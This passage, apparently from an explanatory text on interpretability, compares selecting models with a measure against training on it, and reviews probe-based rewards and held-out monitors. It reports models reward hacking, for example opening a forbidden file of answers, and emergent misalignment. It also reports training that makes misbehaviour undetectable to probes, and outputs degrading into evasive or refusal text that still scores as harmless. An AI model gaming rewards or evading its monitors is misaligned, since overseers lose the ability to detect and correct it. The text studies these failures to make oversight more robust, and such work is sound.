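If *a* is 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing the feature would raise the error by about 0.6, so the feature helps the classifier. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between *a* and zero.

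2. **Judge them.** A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and at the words it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. Of 67 features, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. **Remove them.** The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. **Retrain, if necessary.** The classifier trains again on the same biased biographies, without access to the removed features.

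They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50% if the classifier ignores gender.

| Method | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
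| Removing 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is one of the strongest results for acting on an interpretability measure. A person's judgement worked nearly as well as a balanced dataset, in a setting where Group DRO and DFR could not be used because two of the four groups were empty. The comparison with neurons shows that the sparse features mattered. Neurons did much worse, even though the researchers chose them with labels that SHIFT never used. A person could not have chosen the neurons by inspecting them, since almost none were interpretable.

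The test nevertheless favoured SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the shortcut. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of words, while a feature for a hospital's writing style might be harder to identify. They did not compare SHIFT with the obvious first attempt of deleting names and words such as "she" from the biographies. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could remain in the part they missed.

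Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts during training. They find directions for these concepts using sparse autoencoders or a simpler statistical method, then project them out of the activations while the model learns a new task. In one test, they applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut such answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. A developer still has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions.

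Later tests of sparse autoencoders have been less encouraging, although they mostly measured how well the autoencoders help people understand a model, not edit it. They gave little help in AuditBench and none in CHIVE. The refusal feature that did not carry over from chat to web text is a more direct reason for caution about SHIFT, because removing a feature helps only where that feature still represents the shortcut. SHIFT's task was easier than those audits in one respect. It required only a person who could sort 67 features into relevant and irrelevant and a balanced test set to check the sorting, not a complete or causal explanation of the model.

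## Selecting with a measure compared with training on it

A developer can train twenty networks and keep the one whose saliency maps overlap most with the lungs. The developer can also put the overlap into the training objective, as attribution penalties do. Both approaches produce a network whose maps highlight the lungs, but high overlap is better evidence that the network is sound if training never rewarded it.

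This general problem is known as Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where a statistical pattern usually broke down after policymakers began relying on it to steer the economy. Strathern later gave the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure of a model is useful because good models tend to score well on it. This can stop being true once developers shape models to score well, because there may be easier ways to raise the score than making the model better. Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifiers, for instance, learned to match human highlights in their last layer without relying much more on the highlighted words.

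### One test, two uses

Suppose that 10% of the models a team produces are sound, meaning that they solve the intended problem. A test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 sound ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 unsound ones. A model that passes is therefore sound with a probability of 50%. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})} = \frac{10}{90}\times\frac{90}{10} = 1$$

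If the team discards every model that fails and trains another until one passes, it raises its chance of getting a sound model from 10% to 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the team has to train between five and six on average.

Now suppose the team adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a small change to an unsound model's weights would let it pass without removing the fault, training will probably make that change. Every model then passes, so the last fraction in the formula becomes 1 and the probability that a passing model is sound stays at 10%.

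Selection doesn't help much when sound models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are sound and a sound model is only twice as likely to pass the test as an unsound one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound.

The comparison also assumes that the penalty changes only the test result. A penalty can improve models, as Ross and colleagues' penalty on grey patches did for digit recognition. If training on the measure raised the share of sound models from 10% to 60%, the team would do better than with selection, even if the test became worthless. The team would also need only one training run, but it would need another way to find out that the share had risen.

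### Adding a second test

A second, equally accurate test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 90 sound models that passed the first test, 81 pass the second, compared with 9 of the 90 unsound ones, so a model that passes both has a 90% probability of being sound.

If the second test makes its mistakes on the same models, the same 180 models pass and the probability stays at 50%. Real pairs of tests usually fall between these extremes. For example, if 85% of sound models and 4% of unsound ones pass both, the probability is 70%. Two saliency methods that both highlight bright regions are likely to share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a saliency map and the result of editing the image.

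### Why repeated selection wears a measure out

The 50% figure applies to models drawn at random, but teams use the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a method that always produces unsound models. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Delzer and Bender's long searches for settings had the same weakness.

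A long run of failures should also make the team less confident in the model that finally passes. Suppose the team's methods produce either 20% sound models or none, and both possibilities are equally likely. If the first model passes, the probability that it is sound is 50%, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability is only about 19%, because the failures make it more likely that the methods never produce sound models.

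Selecting with a measure still optimizes for it less strongly than training on it does. A team might compare a few hundred models, whereas training makes thousands of small adjustments to one model, each expected to improve the score.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this kind of deterioration on HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia passages and list the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard's score combines the correctness of the answer with how closely the listed sentences match those chosen by human annotators. The researchers had 75 people rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones on several qualities, including how well each explanation helped them judge the answer.

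Among systems submitted in the same 12-month period, leaderboard scores at first had moderately positive correlations with human ratings. These correlations fell over time, and some became negative. Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several scores might have slowed the decline.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten systems, with few in any one period, and only five people rated each system. Later systems may also have been more alike, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody was exploiting the score. Teams could also train on the target as well as select by it, because the annotated training data are public.

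*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that explanation scores can be exploited. It examines two erasure tests for text, comprehensiveness (removing the highlighted words) and sufficiency (keeping only those words). Because a model can treat the resulting fragments differently from whole inputs, Hsia and colleagues could greatly raise both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They also inflated the EVAL-X scores, which other researchers had designed to resist such tricks.

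### Which measures to train on

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that all training already optimises imperfect proxies for what developers want, such as human ratings. On this view, there is no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internals, and researchers should test which proxies still track what developers want after models are trained on them. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as having a model behave well for reasons other than recognising that it is being tested.

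Nanda adds that training tends to take the easiest route. If a model can do its task well only by getting around a constraint, the constraint has to be very robust. A weaker constraint may be enough to steer training towards a good solution that satisfies it, if one exists.

The main counterargument is that developers need interpretability as a final test. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that after training on behaviour, auditors can still inspect a model's written reasoning and then its activations. If developers train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may only have become undetectable in the activations, and auditors have nothing else to inspect. Nanda replies that interpretability is a collection of techniques, some of which may keep working when others fail, and that its value as a final test is still unproven.

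Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is partly about facts. A team has to train on something, so it has to choose which measures to train on and which to hold out. The choice depends on how much training on each measure improves the model and how much it makes the other measures less reliable.

### Rewards from inside the model

Training a model against a detector can remove the signal the detector relies on without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect. Libon and colleagues (2026) found this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) that stayed fixed during training. Recent experiments with probes are therefore most informative when they include checks that were not used in training.

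Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims by Google's model Gemma 3 12B. Their method has four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model reconsiders each suspect claim and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training cannot alter.
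4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. The other 48 came from inserting corrections into the answer, with 35 from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate and 13 from fixing the corrected claims.

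Several checks suggest that the model did not simply learn to get better scores from the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with access to web search, judged the claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become vague. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their general quality had not changed.

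However, the most important check was not fully independent of the reward. The reward probes were trained to reproduce Gemini's grades, and Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools. A false claim that Gemini grades as true could therefore earn a reward and also pass the final check. Prasad and colleagues audited some grades by hand, which reduces this risk.

Libon and colleagues got better results when they updated the probes after every training step. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to as much as 0.75 with several, on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The test prompts came from a separate benchmark. New probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUC of at least 0.98.

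The same method made other models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but they almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. The harmfulness score counts such answers as harmless, so someone had to examine them to find out what the models had learned.

### Rewarding answers or changing activations

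A probe score can enter training in two ways, which have different effects on the probe. Let τ be an answer, π(τ) the probability that the model gives it, and *z* the probe's score for unwanted behaviour. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathbb{E}\big[z\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla z\big]$$

When training reduces the score, the log π term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The ∇*z* term changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower score, which can directly defeat the probe. Using the score only as a reward leaves out the ∇*z* term.

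Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared the two approaches on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the prompt told it not to open a file containing that target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model initially opened the file in about 15% of attempts, but within ten updates it did so in every attempt. Subtracting a probe score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file.

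The original probe's accuracy at detecting the forbidden action fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, when training included the ∇*z* part. Without that part, accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached at least 0.97 in every case, so the activations still contained the information. But Fel and colleagues tested the probes on text written by the original model, and a trained model's own misbehaviour might look different.

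Chess puzzles were a stricter test of behaviour because training had not included them. The original model opened a forbidden file of solutions in 30% of attempts, while models trained with a probe score did so in at most 0.4%. The chess result matters because the number puzzle's target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so a model could count as solving that puzzle honestly just by learning the pattern.

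Leaving out the ∇*z* part doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the reward came from a frozen copy of the model. After long training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless, so a developer who looked only at the probe would have thought the training had succeeded.

These results are encouraging, but the models were much smaller than the leading ones. *Features as Rewards* and the puzzle experiment also both come from Goodfire, a company that develops such training methods.

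### Keeping a measure held out

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. The hard part is choosing techniques that differ enough. Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original detector:

1. Reuse the original linear probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
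3. Fit a nonlinear probe there.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Use a separate model to examine the input or output.

Using a probe at a different layer is not enough if that probe was fitted before training. When a language model was trained using a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, but newly fitted linear probes still worked.

A new linear probe, held out from training, can also miss information that the model has kept. In an experiment with images of birds on land or water backgrounds, the researchers used a method called LEACE to remove the background information that a linear probe can read from one layer of an image model. A newly fitted linear probe then had an AUC of 0.59, while a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. The model had kept the background in a form that later layers could convert back into one a linear probe can read.

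Nanda worries that retraining a probe throughout training could make a model hard to probe at all. Libon and colleagues did not find this in their models, but a result from a small artificial network in the other study gives it some support. When the researchers recomputed and removed the readable direction at least every ten steps, linear probes recovered almost none of the information, but a nonlinear probe still recovered it almost perfectly.

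Even a measure that isn't used in training can lose accuracy. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to prefer its less toxic answers, as judged by either probes or an ordinary text classifier. Before training, 23% of its answers were toxic. They kept some probes out of training and fitted others afterwards.

| What judged the answers in training | Toxic answers afterwards | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
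|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with the text classifier damaged the probes most, although it never used them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score encourages training to preserve the features the probes read. They ran each method only once, so the ranking could be partly chance. Still, a developer should retest a held-out measure after training rather than assume it still works.

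Held-out measures also need protection from the people who choose between models. A team can fix the measure and its pass mark before training starts, and give the score to someone outside the training group who reports only a pass or a fail. This gives the team less to optimise than an exact score would. The team should record every use of the measure, including failures, because the eleventh attempt in the earlier example meant much less than the first. Once a score has guided several rounds of changes, it has in effect become part of training, and the team needs a new measure for the final decision.

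### Calibrating on known faults

The calculations above depend on how often a test passes sound models and how often it passes unsound ones. Developers can estimate both rates using models whose faults they know, either by planting shortcuts themselves or by using a collection such as AuditBench. They also need comparable models without the fault, because a test that flags every model would catch every planted fault.

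Pass rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. Suppose a test passes 18 of 20 sound models and 2 of 20 faulty ones. The estimated rates are 90% and 10%, but the true rates could plausibly be as unfavourable as 68% and 32%. If 10% of the team's models are sound, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being sound at the estimated rates, but only a 19% chance at the unfavourable ones.

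Planting the same fault at several strengths shows how weak a fault the measure can reliably detect. For example, a team might train models that flatter users in 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of conversations. If the measure misses everything below 25%, a model that passes could still flatter users in one conversation out of ten. Running two measures on the same models also shows how many faults the second catches that the first misses.

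The calibration should include the kind of training the team plans to use. The team can take models with a planted fault, train them against one detector, count how often the fault still occurs, and check how well the other detectors recognise the remaining cases. If those detectors have failed too, they can't serve as held-out measures for that kind of training. If they still work, the team has some evidence for relying on them, although planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.
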